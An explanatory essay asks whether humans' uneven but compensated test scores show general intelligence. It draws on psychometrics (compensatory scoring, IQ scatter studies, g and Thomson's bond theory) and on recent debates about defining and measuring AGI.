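# Do human test scores, in which strengths offset weaknesses, show that humans are general intelligences?

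## What is the argument from human test scores?

General intelligence is the capacity to perform or learn well across a wide range of tasks. People are the usual example, and their test scores are one possible source of evidence. Most tests for people add up marks from separate parts, so someone can do well overall while doing badly in some parts. A good overall result can be read as a sign that people are general intelligences, but the uneven marks behind it can also be read as showing that they are specialists. The question now matters in practice in artificial intelligence (AI), where many definitions of a generally intelligent machine take people as the standard.

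A hypothetical student sits five exams, each marked out of 100. She gets 98 in mathematics, 94 in physics, 70 in history, 52 in English and 36 in French. Her average is 70, which most schools would consider good despite her low mark in French.

Her five marks are her profile. Her total of 350 is a composite score, a single number that combines the marks in a profile. Her peak performance, the level she reaches in her best area, is 98. Breadth is how many kinds of task someone can do at a stated level. Hers shrinks as the level rises, from four papers out of five at 50 marks to three at 60 and two at 90. A classmate with 70 in every paper has the same total, a far lower peak, and full breadth at any level up to 70 but none above it.

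The composite also depends on the weights. The student's average would drop to about 63 if the school counted English and French twice, and rise to about 77 if it counted mathematics and physics twice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this problem has no clean solution for intelligence in general, because for any formula that ranks minds on a single scale, another will be about as plausible and give a very different ranking.

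Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence, and definitions differ on how broad and how strong that intelligence must be. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the term was coined twice. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that could be used almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition added the ability to learn to solve problems new to the system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by whether the machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by scope, which ranges from literally anything to only the human tasks that matter.

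### The argument and its opposite

No single text seems to set out the argument from test scores in full. Reconstructed from steps that different authors hold, it goes like this:

1. People do well overall on broad tests, although they are weak in parts of them.
2. Doing well overall on a broad test shows general intelligence.
3. So people are general intelligences.

Few people would dispute that everyone is weak at some things. Researchers mostly use the word "jagged" for AI systems that have both very high and very low abilities, but Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, apply it to humans because no single person is equally good at everything. They offer no test data for this. The claim that people do well overall is less simple, since "well" needs a comparison. The student does well compared with a pass mark or with her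 classmates. People in general cannot do well compared with their own average, so the first step needs a standard from outside the group, such as a syllabus or the performance of other animals and machines.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, yet it is hard to find anyone who defends that step explicitly. A comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego comes closest. As Erika Johnson reports in the university's account, they judge machines by increasingly demanding levels of evidence, from ordinary conversation up to expert problem solving in several fields, and hold that we judge people in the same way. They therefore infer general intelligence from broad success, though not from a sum of marks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the inference where the test is an IQ test. They argue that skill at its puzzles differs from the capacity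 to respond flexibly to a wide range of real situations, though they allow that the two may go together in people. If so, step 2 could be a reasonable inference about human test-takers even if it does not hold for all minds. Whether that inference can be supported by g, the statistical factor that summarises what different mental tests have in common across people, is a separate question.

Many authors accept the conclusion, but they rarely reach it from test scores. Near its start, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and it then builds a set of tests for machines out of the abilities that psychologists measure in people. Goldfeder and colleagues think this procedure is circular because it defines generality in human terms and then holds up humanity as the model of it. This is a good objection to anyone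 who simply starts from step 3. The student's case at least offers her marks as evidence, although a similar worry applies to who chose the five papers.

The same profile can also be read as showing that the student is a specialist, because her good total depends on two strengths. Without mathematics and physics, her average falls from 70 to just under 53. Jack Qiao makes nearly the same point in a comment on an online forum, arguing that someone good at mathematics may be no good at writing a novel, and that this makes general intelligence a weak idea from the outset. The psychologist Howard Gardner developed the view into a theory that, on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account, says people come equipped for a variety of specific intellectual operations and lack the flexible, all-purpose machinery earlier writers thought they had. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that the generality disappears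 when an average educated adult is asked to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven.

This challenge may not support the opposite reading. It counts only areas in which a person matches the best specialist who ever lived, and by that standard everyone has one such area or none. The student's 36 in French is poor beside her 98 in mathematics, but it shows that she knows some French. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not play even another board game, as *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* points out, and it would have scored nothing on the student's five papers. A "specialist" can therefore be someone who excels in some areas and is moderately able in others, or something that excels in one area and has no ability outside it. The student is a specialist only in the first sense, which is compatible with a fair amount of breadth.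 To go further, the opposite reading would have to state the level below which a weak area counts as a missing one.

There may be no principled level to state, because generality comes in degrees. According to the same page, the methods behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, also learned chess and Atari video games, which makes them more general than Deep Blue but still much less general than a person. By the page's own account, nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality.

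### Three claims in one sentence

One problem is that "humans are general" can mean three things. It can mean that a single person performs well in many areas, that a single person could have learned any of many areas, or that people collectively cover all the areas.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AGI with an individual person. It must match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the same claim, that an ordinary educated person can plan, move about, handle objects, think abstractly and make sense of a scene.

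They rightly keep the claim about learning separate from this. It says that human intelligence can specialise in any given task, whether medicine, plumbing, advanced mathematics or chess, and it could be true of someone who has mastered just one of them. Yampolskiy (2020) writes in *Human ≠ AGI* that an individual can learn only a small subset of domains. This need not contradict the claim, because being able to learn any domain is different from being able to learn all of them. A school-leaver may be capable of becoming a surgeon, a translator or an electrician, but have time for only one or two of these. His other example is a stronger objection. Only a tiny part of the population can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics, and if the reason is ability and not just opportunity, then "any" is too strong for most people. Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, and Demis Hassabis,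 the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagree about how far human learning could reach in principle.

Testing humanity as a whole is different from testing one person. Yampolskiy notes that people cannot copy their skills into one another to form one mind with everyone's abilities. For this reason, he thought in 2020 that a machine combining the existing AI programs would outperform any one person across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity seen as a single agent. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, go further and hold that human intelligence is social and collective, and does not operate mainly at the level of isolated individuals. If they are right, exams that forbid people to work together are poorly suited to measuring it.

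The student's 350 marks bear directly on the claim about individual performance, but only for the five subjects she sat. They are almost no evidence for or against the claim about learning. She may have got 36 in French because she finds languages hard, or because she changed schools and started two years after everyone else, in which case she might have got 80 with the same teaching. Her 98 in mathematics shows that she could learn mathematics, but not that she could learn every other subject. To assess the claim about learning, one would need to know what teaching and practice went into her marks, or to watch her take up something new.

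The claim about humanity is even further from the first step of the argument, which concerns what individual people score. Suppose one student excels in mathematics but not in French, and another gets 96 in French and 41 in mathematics. Together they have excellent marks in both subjects, though neither student does. Similarly, the best marks on each paper might add up to 480, even if no student achieved that total. In ordinary talk, it is easy to confuse what a group can do with what each member can do. "Humans prove theorems and write symphonies" is true of the species, but almost no individual does both, so it cannot replace a claim about individual scores.

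### What people conclude about machines

Some authors argue that since people's abilities are uneven, a machine's can be too without ruling out general intelligence. Chen and his colleagues are the clearest example. They reason that no individual can do everything, so it would be unfair to demand it of a machine. Johnson quotes Chen as saying that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. On this view, if a score of 36 in French does not disqualify the student, one weak area should not disqualify a machine.

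Other authors conclude that a generally intelligent machine must have no serious gaps in its abilities. Hassabis told the newsletter Big Technology that an AGI would exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and he complained that the models of the time were very strong in some things but not consistent. In a longer quotation from the interview, in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he asks for robust behaviour "across the board for all cognitive tasks". Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning. They expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage. This is still a prediction, since they present the ten faculties as a hypothesis.

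Hendrycks and colleagues raise the most specific worry, which is that strengths can stand in for a missing ability and make a machine look more general than it is. Their main example is a model that cannot store new experiences for the long term. It can get by if its users feed it enormous amounts of text at the start of each task, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task lasts days or weeks. They also describe a hypothetical system that scores 90% on their scale but zero for storing memories, and so has a kind of amnesia.

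The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they have different weaknesses in mind. Chen's group points to patchy knowledge and false memories, which people also have, but healthy people are not unable to retain anything new. Morris and colleagues include this difference in their measure of jaggedness. They count a machine as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses resemble the typical human pattern, and only departures from that pattern count against it. This seems a sensible way to decide which gaps are serious if the aim is a machine that can do what people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, however, object to using the human profile as the standard. They argue that every intelligent system has blind spots, and ask why the standard should not instead be apes, which presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling.

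The total mark does not show which gaps are serious. A pupil who scores 100, 95, 85 and 70 in the other papers and zero in French also totals 350, the same as the student. Whether the school passes this pupil depends on its rule for combining marks.

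## How do tests let strong areas make up for weak ones?

A school that requires only an average of 50 would pass both the student with 36 in French and the pupil with zero, since each averages 70. If it also required at least 30 in every paper, only the student would pass. If that minimum were 40, both would fail.

Scoring is compensatory when a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. It is conjunctive when a candidate must reach a minimum in every area. Suppose one candidate gets 60 in all five parts of an exam, and another gets 95, 95, 60, 30 and 20. Both average 60, so they get the same result under a rule based on the average. With a minimum of 50 in each part, only the first candidate passes. The second fails even though his two best scores exceed the minimum by a total of 90 marks and his two worst fall short by a total of 50.

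The ACT, an American college admissions test, lets strong sections make up for weak ones. According to ACT, the organisation behind the test, each section is scored from 1 to 36, and the Composite score is the average of English, mathematics and reading, rounded to the nearest whole number. Someone with 35 in English, 17 in mathematics and 32 in reading therefore gets the same Composite, 28, as someone with 28 in all three. ACT's guide describes 24 to 28 as a strong score for more selective colleges and sets no condition on the mathematics score, although a college can still look at the section scores.

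ACT removed science from the average for everyone who takes the test from September 2025 onward, so a student with 28 in each of the other sections and 16 in science now gets 28 instead of 25. ACT also calculates a "superscore" from a student's best result in each section across all sittings. If she gets 30, 20 and 25 the first time and 22, 29 and 24 the second, both Composites are 25 but her superscore is 28, although she never averaged 28 in a single sitting. The superscore is similar to a score made by pooling the best marks of several students, except that one person earned them all.

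The Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers, also adds up its parts. The multiple-choice test counts for 50% of the total, the essays for 30% and two practical tasks for 20%, on a 400-point scale, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. Missouri's regulations, in the Missouri Board of Law Examiners' *The Bar Examination*, define the total as the sum of a multiple-choice score and a written score. An applicant who scores 150 and 120 therefore gets the same total, 270, as one who scores 135 on both, so both meet or both miss any pass mark set for the total.

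Offsetting fits awkwardly with the purpose of the exam, which NCBE describes as testing what every lawyer should be able to demonstrate before getting a licence. If all the parts are on the same scale, four extra points in the multiple-choice test make up for ten lost in the practical tasks. The rules do limit offsetting to a single sitting. Under NCBE's *What Is the UBE?*, states must give the whole exam in one administration and may not count scores from an earlier one, so a candidate cannot combine good essays from July with a good multiple-choice result from February.

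The Uniform CPA Examination, the US licensing exam for accountants, is conjunctive, meaning that a candidate must score at least 75 in each of its four sections. A candidate who scores 95 in auditing and 70 in taxation has to retake taxation. Candidates can take the sections on separate occasions and need only repeat the ones they fail.

Even this exam lets right answers on one topic offset wrong answers on another within the same section. To prevent this, an examiner would need to set a minimum score for every topic, and then for every kind of question within each topic. Whether a test is conjunctive therefore depends on how finely one divides it. Anyone who says that a general intelligence must have no missing areas faces the same difficulty, because they first have to say what counts as one area.

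### Why examiners often prefer a total

Every mark depends partly on luck, such as which topics come up or how well the candidate slept. Suppose a qualified candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of five parts, and her luck in one part doesn't affect her luck in the others. Her chance of passing all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A conjunctive exam would then wrongly fail almost one qualified candidate in four, and with ten such parts it would fail about four in ten. The problem shrinks if bad luck tends to affect every part together, as it would if she had flu. If she always passed or failed all the parts together, her overall chance would be 95%.

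Chance errors affect an average less because they partly cancel. Suppose the candidate's true level is 60 in every part and the minimum is 50. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% chance of passing a part implies a standard deviation of about 6 marks. The standard deviation for the average of five parts is only 2.7 marks, so she would average below 50 about once in 8,500 sittings.

On the same assumptions, candidates with different true levels would have these chances of passing:

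| True level in the five parts | Average of at least 50 | At least 50 in every part |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 45 | 99.5% | 17% |
| 95, 95, 60, 30, 20 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The candidate with one part at 45 is the difficult case. If that part is essential to the job, she should fail. The conjunctive rule fails her about five times out of six, and the average almost never does. So compensation is more accurate only if the examiner wants to measure average ability. For a pilot who is excellent at navigation but cannot land, averaging would give a precise measure of overall ability when the examiner needs to know whether the pilot can land.

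Examiners can make a conjunctive rule more lenient, but then more unqualified candidates pass. With one retake for each failed part, nearly 99% of the qualified candidates would pass, but so would over a third of those with a true level of 45 in one part. If the examiner instead lowered the minimum from 50 to 46, about 95% of the qualified candidates and 42% of the weaker group would pass. Neither change removes the underlying problem that a short part of an exam gives only a rough measurement.

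Requiring a particular result on every part of a test can also have harsh effects outside exams. Some psychologists who use intelligence tests to help diagnose intellectual disability hesitate to make the diagnosis if a child does noticeably better in one part. Bergeron and Floyd (2013), in *Individual part score profiles of children with intellectual disability*, examined three tests and found that higher part scores would have left between 33% and 80% of the children unidentified, depending on the test and the rule. These rules require low scores rather than high ones, but here too, having more parts makes it more likely that one score will break the condition. Bergeron and Floyd argue against withholding services from children who otherwise meet all the criteria.

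### Offsetting within a single question

One ability can also make up for another within a single question. Given a mathematics problem in French, the student with 98 in mathematics and 36 in French might guess the task from the numbers and the diagram, or might not understand enough to begin. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, describe such cases with item response models. These models give the probability that someone with particular abilities answers a particular question correctly.

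Let θ₁ be her ability in mathematics and θ₂ her ability in French, each on a scale where 0 is average and most people lie between −2 and 2. The compensatory model adds the abilities together before it turns them into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

The weights a₁ and a₂ set how much each ability counts, and the threshold b sets how hard the question is. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.50 where the weighted sum equals the threshold.

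The noncompensatory model gives each ability a logistic function of its own and multiplies the two results:

P = [1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(θ₁ − b₁)))] × [1 / (1 + exp(−a₂(θ₂ − b₂)))]

This is what one would expect if she had to succeed at two steps, first reading the problem and then solving it.

If every weight is 1 and every threshold is 0, someone with abilities of 2 and −2 has a sum of 0, as does someone with 0 and 0, so the compensatory model gives both a 0.50 probability of answering correctly. Under the noncompensatory model, the probability is 0.881 × 0.119, or 0.105, for the person with uneven abilities and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for the person with even ones, who is therefore more than twice as likely to answer correctly.

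The gap widens if the uneven person becomes even better at mathematics. With abilities of 4 and −2, the compensatory model raises the probability to 0.88. The noncompensatory model raises it only to 0.117, and it can't exceed 0.119, the probability of getting through the French, however good the person is at mathematics. Some psychometricians prefer to call the noncompensatory model partially compensatory, because extra mathematical ability still helps slightly.

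An examiner who adds up correct answers may therefore penalise uneven candidates without meaning to. Strong areas fully offset weak ones if each question needs only one ability. But if most questions need several abilities at once, a candidate with a serious weakness will lose marks throughout the exam, so a good total is better evidence of breadth. Burnell and colleagues predict that a machine with a serious weakness in one faculty will fail at some everyday tasks, which assumes that those tasks also need several abilities at once. That seems plausible for many jobs, although people often find ways round a weakness, as the student does when she works from the diagram.

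### How an IQ test arrives at its total

The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) is a widely used IQ test with a compensatory total. *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses* (de Jong, 2023) describes the fifth edition, which provides a general intelligence score and five index scores for narrower abilities. The indexes cover verbal comprehension, visual-spatial skill, reasoning with new material, working memory and processing speed. To get the total, called the full-scale IQ, the examiner adds up the child's scores on seven short subtests, none of which has a minimum required score, and looks up the sum in a table for children of the same age. The table sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two thirds of children fall between 85 and 115.

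The table compares children only with each other. If all children became much better at every subtest, the publisher would draw up new norms and the average would be 100 again. So an IQ score cannot provide the outside standard that the first step of the argument from test scores needs.

The conversion also means that an IQ can differ from the average of its parts. Suppose a test has five parts, each with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and every pair of parts correlates at 0.5. A child with 130 in each part gets a total of about 139, because so few children are that far above average in everything. A child with 160, 160, 130, 100 and 100 also gets about 139, because the total depends on how rare the sum is, however evenly the child reached it.

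Psychologists value the total for much the same reason as examiners do. The publisher's report on the fourth edition, *WISC–IV Technical Report #2* (Williams, Weiss and Rolfhus, 2003), gives the reliability of the full-scale IQ as 0.97, where 1 would mean no measurement error. *Assessing the Psychometric Utility of IQ Scores* (Watkins and Canivez, 2022) concludes that the full-scale IQ is the only score on the fifth edition reliable enough for clinical decisions. Differences between a child's scores are much less reliable, because each difference contains the errors of two scores. When children took the fifth edition twice, the stability of the differences between their composite scores averaged only 0.36, and unusual profiles from the first testing seldom reappeared in the second. Some of the unevenness in any single profile is therefore probably measurement error.

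### Does the total still predict anything when the profile is uneven?

*Construct Validity of IQ in the Presence of Scatter* (2026) says that clinicians are often taught, without empirical support, that a full-scale IQ loses its meaning when the scores behind it differ widely. Such differences are usually called "scatter."

*Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children with Disabilities* (Fiorello, Hale and colleagues, 2007) makes a serious case for the teaching. Fiorello and colleagues divided the variation in children's full-scale IQs into portions that the index scores shared and portions that belonged to only one. The index scores shared little in these children. The researchers took the shared portion to represent global ability, concluded that it was "largely absent", and recommended that psychologists interpret each child's separate strengths and weaknesses.

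Their result describes how the parts of the test relate to one another, but doesn't settle whether the total predicts anything outside the test. Across households with two earners, the two salaries may be unrelated, yet their sum still predicts what a household spends. Similarly, an average of quite separate abilities could predict school results that depend on all of them.

Other researchers matched children with uneven profiles to children with more even profiles who had the same full-scale IQ and were similar in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. If unevenness makes full-scale IQ less meaningful, IQ should predict school achievement less well in the uneven group. One comparison used 412 children from the samples that link the WISC's third edition to an achievement test, 460 children in special education, and 136 children from a similar linking sample for the fourth edition.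 IQ predicted reading and mathematics in all three samples. Taking unevenness into account did not significantly improve the prediction, and neither did letting the link between IQ and achievement differ between the two groups. A second comparison followed children aged 6 to 13 whom psychologists had assessed twice for special education, about three years apart. Their IQ at the first assessment predicted their later achievement even when their profiles had been uneven.

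These results are good evidence that ordinary unevenness does little harm, but they may not be enough to conclude the same about extreme profiles. Both comparisons counted a profile as uneven if a difference between scores was statistically significant, which requires a gap of about 13 points when each score has a reliability of 0.90. The uneven groups might therefore include few children with gaps of 40 or 50 points. An interaction is also hard to detect in a small sample, so the lack of a significant one does not prove that the link was equally strong.

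McGill (2016), in *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score in the Presence of Significant Factor*, studied another intelligence test, the KABC-II, in young people aged 7 to 18 whose scores differed significantly from one another. The data came from a sample of 2,025 that was proportional to the US population. Even in these uneven profiles, the general factor accounted for more of the variation than any narrower ability. The total score strongly predicted school achievement, and the five narrower scores consistently added only trivial amounts of prediction beyond the total. Slaughter, in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*, reports that the total score on the WAIS-IV, the Wechsler test for adults, still predicted achievement in a group with scattered scores.

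The finding that the narrower scores add little needs careful interpretation because the total is built from material in those same scores. If researchers enter the total into the equation first, they attribute to it all the predictive power it shares with the narrower scores. The narrower scores can still show whether weighting them differently would improve prediction. McGill concludes that it would not help much for achievement in general. But in research on the WAIS-IV, verbal comprehension helped predict reading, spelling and oral communication beyond what general ability predicted, although general ability was the most important predictor.

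The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from a small clinic sample. Kim, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Scatter in WISC-V IQ Profiles Weakens the Validity of FSIQ*, went through the records of 76 patients aged 6 to 16, most of whom had autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder or both. They measured scatter as the gap between a child's highest and lowest index scores, which ranged from 11 to 69 points, and estimated how steeply achievement rose with IQ at different amounts of scatter:

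| Gap between highest and lowest index | Rise in overall achievement per IQ point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.125 |
| 15 | 0.918 |
| 30 | 0.712 |
| 45 | 0.506 |

At a gap of 15, two children whose IQs differ by 10 points would differ by about 9 points in overall achievement on average. At a gap of 45, they would differ by about 5. The decline was steepest for basic academic skills, where the rise in score per IQ point fell from 1.132 with no gap to 0.183 with a gap of 45. The total would be almost useless for predicting the basic skills of a child with such an uneven profile.

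The effect is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody in the sample had a gap below 11, so the values at zero are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues tested six measures of achievement and found a significant effect of scatter on four. Only the result for basic skills remains significant if the usual 5% threshold is divided by six to correct for the number of tests. They did not find a significant effect for reading or mathematics separately, which were the two outcomes in the first matched comparison, so both sets of findings can be right. IQ may predict achievement about equally well across the usual range of profiles, and less well for the rare child whose best and worst scores are three standard deviations apart. Testing this would require a larger sample with many such children.

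Part of the dispute is about how to help a child rather than how to predict results. *Is the Demise of IQ Interpretation Justified?* (Hale, Fiorello and colleagues, 2007) defends interpreting each child's own profile on clinical as well as statistical grounds. For example, two children may both have an IQ of 100, but one is average in everything while the other reasons very well and works very slowly. They may get similar marks overall, but only the second has an obvious use for extra time in exams. A psychologist who wants to help needs the profile, provided that the differences in it are real and lasting.

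### What a total establishes about breadth

A total score can predict well without measuring breadth. The overall achievement score that Kim and colleagues used combines reading, mathematics and writing. A child's mathematics may make up for his reading both in this score and in the total used to predict it. The two will then agree even though he reads badly.

A total out of a fixed maximum puts some limits on the profile behind it. The student with 350 out of 500 must have scored at least 50 in three of her five papers, because two perfect papers and three below 50 would add up to less than 350. Her worst mark could still be zero, like the other pupil's mark in French. A student with 450 must have scored at least 50 in every paper, since she lost only 50 marks altogether. So an average of 90 over five papers establishes a fair amount of breadth across those subjects, even under a fully compensatory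 rule.

The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. With ten equal parts, someone can average 90 with full marks in nine and zero in the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical machine, which scores 90% but cannot store memories. With twenty parts, even an average of 95 can include a zero. Adding subjects broadens a test but also makes it easier for a high average to hide a complete failure in one of them. An IQ gives no such guarantee at any level, because it measures a child's position among other children, not a share of the available marks.

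Most people do not average 90 on broad tests, so their average scores alone will rarely show that their abilities are broad. Step 2 of the argument, which infers general intelligence from a good overall result, therefore also requires that people who do well in some areas seldom do terribly in others.

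## Do correlations between abilities show that each person is general?

Correlations offer some support for the idea that people who do well in some areas seldom do terribly in others. A correlation of 1 between two tests means everyone has the same standing on both, relative to other people. A correlation of 0 means high scorers on one do no better than anyone else on the other. Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively across people, so someone with a large vocabulary is also likely to be above average at picturing how a shape would look from behind. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and many explain it by a general ability that everyone has to some degree. If they are right, the pattern is the strongest evidence for the argument from test scores.

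The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in *General Intelligence* in 1904. At one school he compared boys' rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical talent, and how small a difference in pitch they could hear. All fifteen correlations between these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. French and mathematics, the hypothetical student's worst and best papers, correlated at 0.67.

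Only 22 boys provided the pitch results, so by modern methods the correlation of 0.66 between pitch and classics is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.85. Spearman nevertheless proposed as a law that whenever two intellectual activities are at all dissimilar, their correlation comes entirely from some common function, or group of functions. He added that the law needed far more evidence before anyone could accept it as a general principle.

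Much of that evidence came from the American psychologist John Carroll. For *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), he reanalysed more than 460 data sets, which had appeared between 1925 and 1987 and came from 19 countries, most of them Western, according to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*. Carroll arranged abilities in three layers. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, describes these as over 70 specific abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones such as memory and processing speed in the middle, and g at the top. Since then, g has held up better than the broad abilities. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* reanalysed some of the same data with newer methods and concluded that Carroll had probably found too many broad abilities in most of those data sets, and that nearly all of the broad abilities added little information beyond g.

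### How psychologists extract g

The simplest model divides each test score into a part that depends on g and a part that belongs to that test alone:

zᵢ = λᵢg + √(1 − λᵢ²) eᵢ

Here zᵢ is a person's score on test i, g is their level on the general factor, and eᵢ is everything else that affects that score, including luck. All three have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across people. The loading λᵢ is the correlation between the test and g, and its square is the share of the variation in scores that g accounts for. If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

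rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Researchers can't observe g directly, so they look for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. Spearman's loadings were 0.92 for French and 0.86 for mathematics, so the two subjects should correlate at 0.92 × 0.86, or 0.79. The observed correlation was 0.67, but measurement error lowers any correlation between tests. Two gradings of the same boys correlated at 0.84 in French and 0.88 in mathematics, and dividing 0.67 by √(0.84 × 0.88) corrects it to 0.78. The fit is looser for French and English, where the loadings imply 0.83 and the corrected correlation is 0.77.

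By the same figures, g accounts for 74% of the variation in mathematics, 49% in music and only 19% in judging weights. Even in the 1904 data, some abilities depended little on the common factor.

If every pair of tests correlates positively, there is always a weighted sum of the scores in which every weight is positive, so finding one adds nothing to the fact that the correlations are positive. A close fit between a single factor and the whole table of correlations is more informative, because a one-factor model could fail to fit. For Spearman's four school subjects, for example, the model has to reproduce six correlations from four loadings.

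### How much offsetting do the correlations leave?

Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, which is well below the correlations between Spearman's school subjects. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as any single sum can. Its share here is

(1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 37%.

If the ten tests were uncorrelated, the component would account for 10% of the variation, since no sum could account for more than a single test does. The one-factor formula gives each test a loading of √0.3, or about 0.55, so g accounts for 30% of the variation. The component accounts for slightly more because it is a sum of actual scores, and with only ten tests, the parts specific to each test do not cancel completely.

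Since all the correlations are equal, the first component is simply each person's average, up to a change of scale. The other 63% of the variation is the unevenness of people's scores around their own averages. An offset profile is made of exactly this variation. As the correlations rise, more of the variation lies between people's averages and there is less unevenness for strengths and weaknesses to offset:

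| Correlation between each pair of ten tests | Variation between people's averages | Variation within profiles | Chance that someone two standard deviations above average on one test is below average on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 63% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 27% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 9% | under 0.01% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.3, someone two standard deviations above average on one test is expected to score 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, standard deviations above average on another. Such people's scores on the second test have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95, so about 26% of them are below average on it. On average, such a person scores below average on two or three of the nine other tests. Spearman knew that his correlations allowed for such exceptions. The best musician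 at the school was far from outstanding intellectually, and Spearman pointed out that a correlation predicts how often such cases should occur.

Anyone who defends the argument from test scores therefore has to be careful about using both g and offsetting strengths and weaknesses as evidence. If abilities correlated perfectly, everyone's profile would be flat relative to other people's, with no strengths to offset weaknesses. If abilities did not correlate at all, strengths would often offset weaknesses, but there would be no g. The positive manifold is evidence of something general to the extent that people do not have offset profiles. The student's marks of 98 and 36 illustrate the part of human ability that g leaves unexplained, so g can hardly be the reason they show general intelligence.

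The correlations do help the argument in another way. At a correlation of 0.3, only about 0.3% of people who are two standard deviations above average on one test are at least two below average on another, compared with 2.3% of people in general. At the 0.67 that Spearman found for French and mathematics, the figure drops to about three in a million, although normal distributions are seldom reliable so far from the average. People with one great strength are thus unlikely to be terrible in any other given area, but only in the sense of terrible compared with other people.

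### Why do abilities correlate?

The statistical factor may or may not correspond to anything in people's heads. In *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) calls the factor psychometric g and whatever in the brain produces it theoretical g. Researchers have not yet identified theoretical g. Carroll thought a biological basis was likely, but also wrote that g might be merely a "mathematical artifact". John Horn, a psychologist whose model of broad abilities closely resembled Carroll's, rejected g altogether.

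Psychologists now usually combine their work under the name Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC theory, which classifies human abilities into g, broad abilities and narrow abilities. McGrew, who knew both men, reports that neither was happy with a label that implied that they agreed about g. McGrew also compared models of 46 tests. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, a model with g above the broad abilities scored 0.871 and one in which the broad abilities merely correlated with one another scored 0.880, so the data hardly distinguish between them.

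Spearman attributed g to a kind of mental energy. More recent proposals for a single cause include processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, accept that such factors play a major role in intelligence, but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause of g. If one of them were, each person would have some amount of a resource that all mental tasks draw on, which is close to what people usually mean by a general capacity. But a common cause need not be a capacity. Childhood malnutrition could lower all of a person's scores, and differences in nutrition would then produce positive correlations even between abilities that shared no mental process.

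The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested that test scores could correlate without a common cause. In his theory, the mind contains many small, independent processes, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds of equal importance and each test uses 300 at random. Any two tests then share about 90 bonds, so their scores correlate at about 90/300, or 0.3. More generally, if one test uses a share p of the bonds and another uses a share q, their expected correlation is √p × √q. This is the one-factor formula, with √p and √q as the loadings. With ten tests that each use 300 bonds, the first component would again account for 37% of the variance, even though nothing in the mind would correspond to g.

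If Thomson was right, a person's breadth comes from having many small parts, or bonds, that different tasks can recombine. Van der Maas and colleagues repeat three objections to this theory from two defenders of g, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though one would expect narrow tests to use few bonds. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while two that look alike, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare the rest.

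The objection about loadings seems the weakest, since a test that looks narrow may still use many bonds. How similar two tests look is also a poor guide to what the brain does during them. The objection from brain damage is serious for the random version of the theory. If ten tests each use a random 30% of the bonds, a bond used by one test has only about a 4% chance (0.7⁹) of being used by none of the other nine. Damage that affected only one test would have to hit mostly these few bonds. A version in which related bonds lie close together in the brain would better explain such damage.

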